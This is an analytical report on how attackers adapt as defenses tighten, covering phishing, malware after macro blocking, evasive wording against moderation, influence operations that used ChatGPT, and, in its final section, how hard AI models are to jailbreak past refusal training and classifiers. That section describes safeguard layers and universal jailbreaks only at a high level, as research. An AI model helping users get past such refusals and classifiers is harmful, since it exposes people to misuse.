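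Technical disguises haven't disappeared either. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 386 phishing emails that people had reported to a French organization in 2024. In 47.0% of them, the main text was inside an image, where a filter that reads only text can't see it. Another 15.3% contained ordinary-looking text hidden from the recipient, such as passages from Wikipedia, which the researchers think is there to mislead filters. Such an email may look normal to its reader but have very unusual code. Some of these tricks may backfire. SpamAssassin tended to rate emails with badly formed HTML as more suspicious, and those with their text in images as less suspicious.

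### Displacement or selection?

A spam trap records whatever spammers send to it, usually before any filter has acted. Selection by filters changes only the mix of messages that get through, so it can't explain why invalid dates became rarer in the Spam Archive, which comes from such traps. The spam being sent must have changed. But the archive doesn't show whether this was displacement, with the same spammers switching methods, or new spammers replacing old ones, because spammers usually forge the sender's address and researchers can't follow one spammer from year to year.

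Reported phishing emails have often already passed through a filter, so selection by filters could explain at least part of the trend towards phone numbers in fake invoices. Suppose scammers always send 930 fake invoices with links and 70 with phone numbers. Without a filter, 7% of the invoices that arrive have phone numbers. If a filter blocks 92% of those with links and none of those with phone numbers, about 74 with links and all 70 with phone numbers get through. Invoices with phone numbers then make up 49% of those that get through, even though scammers are sending the same mix as before.

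This would require link filters to have improved enormously, and attackers adopting a new method more easily explains the sharp change between 2024 and 2025. The change may also reflect a few large campaigns, because Park and colleagues removed exact duplicates but did not group variants of the same email. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the emails that filters blocked, which neither collection was designed to include.

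Traps and reports also reveal little about which attacks succeed. Park and colleagues could partly measure this for emails that demanded cryptocurrency, because anyone can look up payments in most such currencies. Of the 2,539 payment addresses they found, 215 had received money, about $415,000 in total. There is no such public record for fake invoices or stolen passwords.

Both methods of collection also miss some attacks more than others. An attacker who has studied a company and writes to its accountant will never email a spam trap. People report the emails they recognize as fraudulent, so the most convincing ones are the least likely to be reported. The traps also change over time. Betts and colleagues note that the Spam Archive received far fewer messages after 2018 because one of its domain names had expired. Someone looking only at the totals could mistake this for a decline in spam.

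### Business email compromise

Business email compromise is the attack that best fits Graham's prediction, but these collections are poorly suited to measuring it. A criminal poses as an executive, a colleague or a supplier and asks an employee to send money or change the bank details for a payment. Sometimes the criminal has broken into the real person's account, so even the address is genuine. The email needs no malicious link or file, and its content matches requests that real executives and suppliers make every day, which makes it hard to catch with a filter that examines only content. Companies therefore also rely on checks outside the email, such as calling the supplier on a number they already have before changing bank details.

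The closest category in Park and colleagues' data is requests that seem to come from within the recipient's company. These emails made up only 0.2% of the total (6,499 messages). Of these, 60% asked for a reply and 18% asked for a click.

Financial losses show a very different pattern. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims of online crime, and its annual report for 2024 lists both complaints and losses.

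| Type of crime, 2024 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 193,407 | $70 million | about $360 |
| Business email compromise | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | about $129,000 |

Phishing and spoofing drew nine times as many complaints as business email compromise, but business email compromise cost victims about 40 times as much. The true gap in losses is probably smaller, because a criminal may first use a phishing email to get into an executive's account, and the money lost later may then count as business email compromise. Many victims of either crime also never report it.

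One year's losses can't show that filters drove criminals toward this kind of fraud. Companies make large payments in response to emailed requests, which would attract criminals even without spam filters. But the figures show that the number of malicious emails is a poor measure of the harm they cause. By these figures, preventing half of the losses from business email compromise would have saved about $1.4 billion, or 20 times as much as preventing all the losses recorded under phishing and spoofing.

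## How did malware and intrusions change as detection improved?

A macro is a small program stored inside an Office document. Many companies use macros to automate repetitive tasks, such as updating a monthly spreadsheet, and for years criminals used them to install malware. The attacker emailed a document, convinced the recipient that it was important, and needed them only to click the button that enabled macros. In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would block XL4 macros, an old kind specific to Excel, by default. In February 2022, it announced a similar block on VBA macros, which work across Office. Because these dates are public and security companies were already tracking many of the attackers, researchers can use this case to answer questions about switching that they couldn't answer with the spam archives.

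Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that the VBA block depends on a label called the Mark of the Web, which Windows adds to files from the internet, including email attachments. Office used to show a warning with a button to enable macros. For files with the mark, the new warning has no such button, and a user who still wants the macros has to remove the mark in the file's properties. Companies can exempt their own macros, for example by signing them.

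Container files, such as ISO and RAR files, hold other files. Windows put the mark on the container but not on the document inside, so Office didn't treat that document as coming from the internet. A container could also hold a program, or a shortcut that starts one, in which case the attacker didn't need a macro.

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) counted email campaigns that the security company's analysts had examined by hand. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the use of macros fell by about 66%, while that of ISO files rose by more than 150%. Campaigns with shortcut files rose by 1,675%, which is possible only if there were very few to begin with (an increase from four to 71, for example).

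Campaign counts suggest that attackers didn't become less active. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Proofpoint saw almost 700 campaigns with VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many with XL4 macros, or fewer than 120 a month combined. According to Dataconomy (2022), monthly campaigns with container files rose from roughly 70 to nearly 200. That increase would have more than offset the loss of every macro campaign. But some campaigns belong in both groups, because a container can hold a document with macros, and campaign counts don't show how many emails each campaign sent or how many computers it infected.

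### Switching before the block arrived

Proofpoint's figures end before Microsoft's VBA block was generally in force, yet they show VBA campaigns falling from an average of nearly 60 a month in 2021 to about 21 by June 2022. Microsoft gave the block to preview users in April 2022. In July it briefly reversed the decision after customers complained, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022). It began rolling the block out to its Current Channel on July 27, and some business customers didn't get it until January 2023.

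Attackers must have changed what they were sending, apparently because they expected macros to stop working. The block can't have produced this change just by filtering out attacks, because Proofpoint counts the emails that attackers send, and the block acts only later, when someone opens the document.

Individual groups changed the files they used to deliver malware. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using ISO files had started doing so after January 2022, and at least ten groups had started using shortcut files since February. The group behind the Emotet malware sent enough Excel files in March to cause a spike in XL4 macros by itself, and soon afterwards it also tried shortcut files. Darktrace, another security company, describes how the operators of Qakbot, a rival type of malware, replaced Office attachments with web-page files that assemble the malware in the victim's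 browser. They then exploited a newly disclosed flaw in a Windows support tool, and later moved to files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program.

This is displacement, and the evidence for it is stronger than any in the spam archives, though it still lacks a comparison group. Email scanners were also looking for macros, and some attackers might have moved to containers even without the block. But Proofpoint had predicted that attackers would look for ways around the block, and the methods that grew fastest avoided it.

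Its researchers got one detail wrong when they predicted that attackers would favor Excel add-in files, which remained much less common than ISO or shortcut files. The case therefore gives more support to the prediction that attackers would switch than to anyone's ability to predict what they would switch to.

### From disk images to links

The first substitutes didn't last. GBHackers reports that Microsoft closed the ISO gap in November 2022. IBM (2024) found that ISO files made up only 3% of the malicious containers and archives in the emails it saw in 2023. IBM attributes this to filters, which can treat disk images such as ISO files as suspicious because people rarely email them for legitimate reasons. OneNote attachments surged briefly in early 2023, and IBM thinks the surge ended because Microsoft blocked dangerous files embedded in them. Emails with VBA macros fell by another 93% that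 year.

Several groups, including two known for spreading Qakbot, moved to links and PDF attachments. IBM says this is probably because so many legitimate emails contain them that defenders can't block them all. This fits the theory that attackers end up imitating whatever defenders can't block without disrupting legitimate use. Before moving to links and PDFs, the groups used several odd-looking file types that defenders hadn't yet learned to stop. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes this as a period of experimentation in which one group would try a technique and others would copy it within weeks or months.

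Many attackers made much less effort to look legitimate. More than 80% of the files inside the malicious archives IBM examined were ordinary Windows programs, which a careful recipient should never open. The flaw attackers exploited most often by email was in an old part of Office, and Microsoft had released a fix for it in 2017. As with spam, a method can keep working for years after a defense exists if enough people don't use the defense.

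By 2025, a lure called ClickFix had become popular. A web page pretends to check that the visitor is human or to fix a fault, and asks the visitor to run a command that downloads malware onto their own computer. The attacker doesn't have to send a document, so the macro block doesn't stop the attack, and the command comes from someone entitled to use the machine. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business, says dozens of groups adopted the technique in 2025.

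ClickFix still accounted for only about 2.7% of the attacks that browser defenses blocked, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which combines data from almost a hundred organizations. The true share could be higher, since browser defenses can only count the attacks they recognize.

### Using the administrator's tools

An intruder inside a network can avoid bringing in malware by using programs already installed there, which security researchers call living off the land. For example, Windows includes tools for running commands on many computers at once, which administrators use every day to install updates or fix faults. An intruder can use the same tools to explore the network, copy files or switch off protections.

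In *Survivalism* (2021), Frederick Barr-Smith, Xabier Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues studied about 31.8 million samples of Windows malware. On average across their collections, 9.4% of samples used programs already present in Windows, compared with 26.3% of samples from advanced persistent threats, the skilled and often state-backed groups that go after particular targets. The researchers also tried such techniques against ten popular antivirus products, which often failed to detect them.

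In 2021, living off the land was common but far from universal. The two figures may differ because disguise takes extra work, and a group that wants to stay inside one valuable network has more reason to do it than a criminal who infects computers at random. The study covers only malware. An intruder who types commands by hand leaves no sample to collect, so 9.4% is not an estimate of how many intrusions involve living off the land.

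Other intruders install legitimate software that the company may already allow. IT departments use remote management programs to control employees' computers from a distance, and intruders want the same control. Verizon found that in complex intrusions, use of these programs grew by 240% in a year, while use of backdoors and similar remote-control malware fell by 27%.

They think intruders are switching to legitimate tools because defenders have become better at spotting traditional hacking tools. That is plausible, but the share of all breaches involving backdoors or similar malware rose slightly, from 14% to 16%, so any replacement of this kind of malware by legitimate tools is far from complete.

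### Logging in with someone else's password

The most direct way for intruders to look like legitimate users is to log in with those users' passwords. They get passwords by phishing, from old data leaks, or from infostealers, which are malware that collects saved passwords. They can also buy access from brokers. In the offers that Verizon examined, access through an ordinary account typically cost about $700, and an administrator's account about $1,300. These prices are low for ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, since the median ransom payment in 2025 was $139,875.

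A system accepts a stolen password just as it accepts one typed by its owner, so defenders have to look at the context of the login, such as the time, the location or what the user does next. An administrator working late from a hotel may look more suspicious than an intruder who has studied the company's habits. Many companies therefore ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code on the user's phone. Some intruders respond by phoning the company's help desk, posing as an employee and asking staff to reset that second check. Mandiant reports that one group has used this kind of voice phishing for years.

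Leaked passwords are so common that their role in any one attack is hard to establish. Verizon found that 73% of ransomware victims had a password leak or an infostealer infection within the year, and half of those had one in the 95 days before the attack became public. This is not strong evidence that the leaks led to the attacks, because even small organizations in the data typically had seven leaks a year, or about one every 52 days. A leak in the previous 95 days would be unsurprising at a company that had not been attacked.

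### Does 82% malware-free mean that malware has declined?

The most cited statistic for this shift comes from the *2026 Global Threat Report* by the security company CrowdStrike. In 2025, 82% of the company's detections were malware-free, up from 51% in 2020. According to the report, intruders used valid passwords and trusted systems to blend into normal activity.

The figure is a share, so it can rise because malware-free attacks increased or because attacks with malware decreased. Suppose CrowdStrike made 100 detections in 2020. Either of the following changes would produce its 2025 figure.

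| Case | Malware-free | With malware | Total | Malware-free share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 51 | 49 | 100 | 51% |
| 2025, if only malware declined | 51 | 11 | 62 | 82% |
| 2025, if only malware-free attacks grew | 223 | 49 | 272 | 82% |

The total falls by more than a third in one case and nearly triples in the other. The fall could be due entirely to selection, if better filters deleted malware before CrowdStrike could record a detection, which would be good news.

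CrowdStrike's ability to find malware-free attacks may also have changed. The company reports that its own hunting for intruders in cloud systems contributed to the large increase in intrusions it identified there. The same could be true outside the cloud, since a company that once looked mainly for malicious files will find more malware-free intrusions when it starts looking for odd behavior. Its customers have probably changed since 2020 as well. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't correct for these changes.

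A malware-free detection can also be part of an attack that depends on malware. An infostealer on an employee's home computer may supply the password for a login that involves no malware, or an intruder may use ordinary Windows tools for days before releasing ransomware. This may be why Verizon's figure is so different from CrowdStrike's. Verizon found malware in 63% of breaches, a share that has been rising, largely because of ransomware. It counts whole breaches, in which malware can appear at any stage, while CrowdStrike counts detections. Verizon also collects cases in bulk from ransomware gangs' public activity, which makes malware look more common.

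The two figures are compatible. Verizon's shows that most serious intrusions still involve malware at some point, so CrowdStrike's doesn't mean that attackers usually do without it.

### How intruders get in

In their latest data, Verizon and Mandiant both found that stolen passwords account for a shrinking share of the ways intruders first get in. That share would be growing if intruders were mainly moving toward valid accounts. Verizon's data covers November 2024 to October 2025, and Mandiant's covers its investigations in 2025. The table gives the previous year's share first where a comparable figure is available.

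| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20% → 31% | 32% |
| Stolen passwords | 22% → 13% | 16% → 9% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: email only) | 16% → 16% | 14% → 6% |
| Deceiving someone in a live conversation (Mandiant: voice only) | 6% | 11% |

Verizon's figure for stolen passwords fell partly because a new category for live deception took over some of the cases. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%, still lower than before. But it counts only how intruders first got in. Verizon found that intruders abused passwords at some point in 39% of breaches, so in most of those breaches they had first got in another way. An intruder may break in conspicuously and then use passwords to pass as an employee.

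Exploiting a software flaw is hard to describe as imitating a legitimate user, since it makes a program do something its developers never intended. Its growth may have more to do with defenders falling behind. Companies fully fixed only 26% of the most critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, while the number the typical company had to fix rose from 11 to 16. Intruders also choose equipment that defenders can't easily monitor. In a blog post also called *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, notes that espionage groups target routers and similar devices because these usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers. This is displacement to a different place, where intruders don't have to imitate legitimate users if nobody is monitoring the equipment.

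Live deception fits the theory better. Kutscher says that email phishing declined as automated defenses improved, and that attackers turned to voice calls instead. Attackers first got in through email phishing in 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022, and that share fell every year afterward. Phone calls are hard to filter, and help-desk staff are supposed to help people who call. The shift to calls resembles the move from links to phone numbers in fake invoices.

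The evidence for a switch is weaker than Kutscher suggests, though. Mandiant refined its categories for the latest report to separate live conversations from email, which could account for some of the drop in 2025. Verizon's figure for phishing didn't fall, and its figure for live deception was about the same as the year before. The two companies also see different victims. Mandiant's are organizations that had an intrusion serious enough to investigate, and Verizon's change from year to year as contributors join and leave.

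### Did infections or losses fall?

The macro case shows that particular groups abandoned a particular method at about the time a defense against it was announced, which CrowdStrike's series can't show. Business customers who were still waiting for the block in late 2022 also benefited, because attackers had already moved to other methods and were sending them fewer malicious macros. On that narrow measure, it is a case of diffusion of benefits.

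But none of these sources shows whether fewer computers were infected as a result. Campaigns using containers and links could have infected as many computers as macros had, or far fewer if the new methods needed more steps from the victim. Because Microsoft released the block in stages, researchers could have compared infections from all kinds of email on similar computers with and without it between July 2022 and January 2023. That comparison would probably still understate the benefit, since computers without the block also benefited when attackers gave up on macros.

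The number of breaches in Verizon's report rose to a record of more than 22,000, but partly because Verizon added contributors and collected more data from public sources, so it can't settle the matter either.

Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 44%. But the share of victims who refused to pay also rose, from 65% to 69%, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Verizon credits this partly to victims being better able to recover. Defenders seem to have reduced what criminals earn from a successful attack, even though they may not have reduced the number of successful attacks.

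Ransom payments are only part of what victims lose. An attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 disrupted online sales for weeks and cost the company an estimated £300 million. Criminals are responding to victims' improved ability to recover. Mandiant found that ransomware gangs now systematically attack backups and the systems needed to restore them, to give victims more reason to pay.

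## How did abuse on social platforms change as moderation tightened?

Social media companies forbid many things that spam filters aren't designed to catch, including racist abuse, encouragement to starve oneself and propaganda from a government posing as someone else. Moderators can hide a search term, delete a post or close a whole community. Some users respond by changing their words, others move elsewhere, and a few well-funded ones get real people and institutions to speak for them. Users who have broken no rule also change their behavior in response to moderation, which makes this history harder to interpret than that of malware.

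### New spellings for restricted tags

In 2012, Instagram began restricting hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders, blocking searches for some and putting a warning in front of others. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues analyzed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users had respelled the 17 restricted tags in the study, producing about 40 variants of each on average, and the variants became more complex over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the communities that used the variants. Posts there also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often.

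Chancellor's university announced the study under the headline *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help – It Makes It Worse* (Georgia Tech, 2016), which is stronger than the figures support. The researchers had no version of Instagram without the restrictions to compare with, and the site grew many times over in those years. People who take the trouble to learn a misspelled tag are likely to be the most committed members, so selection alone would make their posts more extreme than average, even if the restrictions had made nobody worse. Casual users who searched for the ordinary tag, found nothing and gave up would barely appear in the data.

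Users did respell blocked terms, but perhaps not only to evade the block. Stewart and colleagues, in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), tracked spellings across more than two million Instagram posts and found that they drifted further and further from the originals. Changing one letter is enough to get past a block on an exact spelling, so evasion explains the drift only if Instagram was also blocking the milder variants. Posts with the stranger spellings got more likes, and newcomers who adopted them tended to stay active for longer. These newcomers drove the change rather than copying it from older members. The block may have started the practice and approval from other members may have kept it going, in which case lifting the block wouldn't necessarily end it.

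People now call such wording algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak". *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate speech research, gives the examples "unalive" for kill or suicide and "seggs" for sex. Images can also serve as code. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos that use pictures of deer and fawns to romanticize being frail and underfed. A filter that checks only text will miss these pictures, and a filter that flagged deer would mostly catch harmless videos.

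Coded language has a drawback, because a post that nobody understands can't persuade or recruit anyone. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) measured this trade-off with seven language models and 700 examples of English COVID-19 misinformation, disguised to five different degrees. Heavier disguise made the examples harder to detect but also harder to understand. Both relationships roughly followed S-shaped curves, so within a certain range a little more disguise makes a big difference. Evaders do best with enough disguise to reduce detection but not enough to reduce understanding.

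That experiment, however, used language models in place of human readers. Members of a real community learn its code from one another, and may understand a post that neither a model nor an outsider could. Disguised posts probably lose less of their meaning for these members than the experiment suggests, and more when the writer is trying to reach strangers.

### What a filter catches when it learns the code

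Adding abusers' new code words to a filter can also block people who discuss suicide, sex or illness without breaking any rule, because they often use the same words to avoid the same filter. Someone mourning a friend may write "unalive" because they fear that TikTok will show a video containing "suicide" to fewer people. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) gives the example of TikTok users who write "leg booty community" for "LGBT community", even though the subject isn't forbidden.

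*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), a study of eating-disorder content on TikTok, shows how much the two groups can overlap. The researchers listed hashtags that seemed designed to evade moderation and counted how often each appeared alongside mainstream ones. The table shows some of them; #edvent is a tag for venting about an eating disorder.

| Hashtag | Times used | With #recovery | With #edvent |
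|---|---|---|---|
| #anarecovry | 61 | 55 | under 10 |
| #edrecov | 58 | 44 | 16 |
| #edsheeranrecoveryy | 102 | 57 | 16 |
| #edrecocery | 138 | 69 | 21 |
| #ednotsheeren | 36 | under 10 | 31 |
| #edtt | 39 | under 10 | 39 |

Blocking #anarecovry would mostly remove posts that also carry #recovery. Some of those posts may not be about recovery, since adding a respectable hashtag is an easy way to disguise a post. But a filter based only on hashtags can't separate them from the sincere ones. Fans of the singer also use #edsheeran, another tag on the researchers' list.

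Even a filter that considers context will block many innocent posts if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 10,000 videos contain "unalive" and 200 of them encourage suicide. Blocking the word would stop all 200, along with 9,800 innocent videos. A filter that considers context might catch 90% of the harmful videos with a false positive rate of 5%. It would block 180 harmful videos and 490 innocent ones, so almost three-quarters of what it blocked would be innocent.

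In the game-theoretic models described earlier, attackers start to behave more like legitimate users. On social platforms, legitimate users have also started to behave more like attackers, because a crude filter gave both groups a reason to avoid the same words. Each new block can repeat the process, and the people it catches by mistake may be the ones who most need to talk. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) warns that very strict moderation of eating-disorder communities can silence personal accounts and remove support that members depend on.

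Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to help organizations when someone selects a tag. Instagram could also suggest terms related to recovery in the search box. Users would then have less reason to invent new spellings, though the harmful posts would be easier to find.

### When Reddit closed two communities

In 2015 Reddit closed several of its forums, called subreddits, for harassment. The best known were r/fatpeoplehate, whose members mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a forum for racism against Black people. Closing a subreddit doesn't remove its members from the site, so they could have taken their abuse to other subreddits.

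Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), looked for this in more than 100 million posts and comments. They extracted words characteristic of the two forums and kept the hateful ones. They counted how often members used those words before and after the ban, and compared the members with similar users who had not belonged to either forum.

More accounts than expected stopped posting on Reddit, and those that stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. Many other subreddits received an influx of former members, but hate speech there didn't change significantly.

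This is good evidence that the abuse did not simply spread across the site, and the comparison group makes it much stronger than a before-and-after count. But the measure depends on a list of words from the old forums, so it would miss members who stayed hateful in new language. That seems less likely than on Instagram, because Reddit closed forums rather than blocking particular words. Members also lost the company of people who rewarded such posts, and had to deal with the moderators and habits of other subreddits.

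Someone whose account went silent may have given up, opened a new account or left for another site. If many people had returned under new names and carried on as before, hate speech should have risen elsewhere on Reddit, and it did not rise in the subreddits that took in former members. But Reddit data can't show what people did after leaving the site.

### Communities that built their own sites

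*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2020) examines r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who resent women over their own lack of sexual relationships. Facing sanctions from Reddit, both communities set up independent websites and urged their members to move there. The paper compares activity and language before and after each move, for the community as a whole and for individual users.

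| Community | Where researchers looked afterward | Size and activity | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown | The rest of Reddit | More accounts than expected stopped posting | Hate speech fell by at least 80% among accounts that stayed |
| r/The_Donald | Its own website | Fewer posts, active users and newcomers | Signs of toxicity and radicalization increased |
| r/Incels | Its own website | Fewer posts, active users and newcomers | No comparable increase |

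So the 80% fall on Reddit doesn't mean that members of the banned forums posted 80% less hate speech overall. Some people in such communities carry on elsewhere, and in one of the two migrations they became more hostile. But both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers after they moved, partly losing the advantage of a forum on Reddit, which can recruit people who came to the site for something else.

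Both communities in the study had enough members and organization to build a website and persuade people to use it. The sample leaves out banned communities that tried this and failed or never tried. Since even these two lost activity, moving is probably harder for most banned communities. The increase in hostility is less safe to generalize because it appeared in only one of the two cases.

There are two possible reasons why a community might be more extreme after it leaves Reddit. Its moderate members may have stayed behind, making the group more extreme even though no individual changed. Or members may have become more extreme on a site with looser rules. Following individual users helps separate these explanations, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found signs that r/The_Donald's users had become more extreme. But researchers can follow only people they can identify on both sites, and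 people who kept a recognizable identity through the move were probably quite committed already.

A community can become more toxic and still produce less toxic content in total. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts a day and 10% of them, or 1,000, are toxic. If the forum moves to another platform and drops to 5,000 posts a day, 15% of them toxic, it produces 750 toxic posts. The toxic share would have to double to offset the drop in activity. Fewer outsiders would also see those posts.

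This calculation treats all toxic posts as equally harmful, but a small group planning violence is more dangerous than a large one trading insults, and a count of hostile words can't distinguish them very well. The bans look like a success if the main concern is abuse of ordinary Reddit users. Their effect on the risk of a few members turning to violence is still unclear, and the r/The_Donald result is a reason for concern.

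### Influence operations with real employees

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran large numbers of fake accounts on Facebook and other sites. Facebook, now Meta, then became much better at finding such accounts. Its 2021 review of the more than 150 influence operations it had removed since 2017 described a shift from large networks of fake accounts to smaller, better-targeted operations, some of which recruited real people. In 2020, for instance, people linked to the Internet Research Agency created a supposedly independent news site and hired freelance journalists who didn't know who was paying them.

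Facebook credited its own enforcement with much of this shift, which is plausible because a real journalist's account would pass a check for fake accounts. But the review covers only the operations that Facebook caught, and the company had obvious reasons to see its work as effective. Facebook may also have missed harmful activity by legitimate accounts because it focused on fake ones, according to an internal report mentioned in Engadget's *Facebook reveals how influence campaigns changed between the 2016 and 2020 elections*.

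A more elaborate case came to light in October 2026, when OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to two operations. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a Social Research Center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They controlled it through an invented person and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published seems to have been original research that these employees did in good faith.

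Such an article can be entirely true and follow the platform's rules. The author is a real person using a real name, and the deception is about who commissioned the work and why. A moderator who reads the article and checks the author's account will find nothing wrong.

In cruder parts of the operation, the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. In internal memos, the operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet did report one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a member of the European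 Parliament suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, and they were the first it had reported as high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

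### Did moderation push them there?

NPR reports that campaigns that placed stories in established media seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This gives operators a good reason to prefer established outlets, though it may have little to do with moderation. Readers would trust a publication they know more than a stranger's comment even if platforms never removed fake accounts.

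Front organizations are also much older than social media moderation. OpenAI said that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The Iranian group was still posting comments in bulk while it placed articles, so it had added a method instead of switching. A list of operations that one company caught can't show whether the same operators dropped fake accounts after a crackdown.

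The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and those reports described the operation. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught". A similar research center whose managers wrote their own reports might never have come to OpenAI's attention. The reports were not entirely reliable, since the operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

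Using respected names doesn't guarantee an audience. In August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian campaign to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website contained copied and misattributed academic work. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, later reported that the site also listed at least three of the think tank's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Even so, the campaign seems to have reached few people.

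### What platforms' published rates leave out

Platforms often report their progress with two figures. The proactive detection rate is the share of the content they acted on that they found before any user reported it. Prevalence is an estimate of how often people see content that breaks the rules, usually as a share of all views. Platforms calculate prevalence from reviewers' decisions on a random sample of views.

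The proactive rate doesn't account for content that nobody found. Suppose users post 1,000 abusive messages. Classifiers find 95, users report another 5, and the other 900 go unnoticed. The proactive rate is 95% because classifiers found 95 of the 100 messages detected, even though the platform missed nine out of ten overall. If 9,000 messages had gone unnoticed, the rate would still be 95%.

In 2021, Facebook was reporting that it found about 97% of the hate speech it acted on before users reported it. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed that year estimated that the company acted on as little as 3–5% of the hate speech on the site. Both figures can be true, because the 97% covers only the hate speech Facebook acted on. Facebook replied that prevalence was the better measure, and that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in nine months.

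Prevalence is a better measure because a random sample can include posts that classifiers missed and nobody reported, but it still depends on reviewers recognizing abuse. Suppose 10 views in every 10,000 are of hate speech, all of it overt, and reviewers recognize 90% of it, so they record 9. Now suppose the users whose posts drew 6 of those views switch to a code that reviewers recognize only 10% of the time. Reviewers will record 3.6 of the overt views and 0.6 of the coded ones, or 4.2 in all. Reported prevalence drops by more than half, even though people see as much hate speech as before.

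Larger samples would make that estimate more precise but not more accurate. It would help to use reviewers who know the community's current code and to recheck unflagged posts after investigators decipher a new term. Neither step would catch the Social Research Center's articles, because they broke the rules by hiding their sponsor, which even a perfect review of their content would not reveal. Identifying the sponsor takes other evidence, such as who logs in, who pays the staff or, in this case, what the operators told their bosses.

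## Which jailbreaks still work as AI models are hardened?

A company that runs an AI model can stop a harmful request at several points. Refusal training rewards the model for declining harmful requests. Many companies also use classifiers, which are usually smaller models that monitor conversations. An input classifier checks a request before the main model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer before or while the user sees it. In account monitoring, automated systems and investigators look for patterns of abuse over days or weeks and close the accounts responsible. Google uses all three defenses for its Gemini models.

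A jailbreak that gets the model to answer still has to get past the classifiers. A user who gets past both the model's refusals and the classifiers may lose the account a week later, but will already have the answers.

Jailbreak benchmarks leave out account monitoring, and many test the model without its classifiers. Researchers take a fixed list of harmful requests, rewrite each one with a known jailbreak method, and have another model grade the answers. The resulting attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show how long the method took to invent or, for reasons covered earlier, whether the answers would help anyone.

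### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, instead measures how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak. Its testers pose as attackers and search for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies compares this to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful information, rather than a way to make a model say something toxic once.

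The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the older one, using a weakness that was already public. The newer one required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, and both jailbreaks worked about equally well.

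This is good evidence that hardening works, though it compares only two models and Davies calls time a "pretty rough" metric. The testers had probably become more skilled in the meantime, in which case the figure understates the improvement. A novice would take far longer than the institute's experts.

Hardening has made successful attacks much harder to develop, but the institute has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

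The improvement is also very uneven. Davies gives two further comparisons.

| Comparison | Harder to jailbreak | Easier to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older model, biological requests | over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Same model, biological and other harmful requests | about 5 hours | about 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | about 5 hours | about 30 minutes |

Companies have put most of their effort into defending against biological misuse, and a classifier trained to detect it does nothing about other kinds of misuse. More capable models are not necessarily safer, since general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks in data from a public attack competition. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect because anyone can download them, remove the refusal training and switch off the classifiers.

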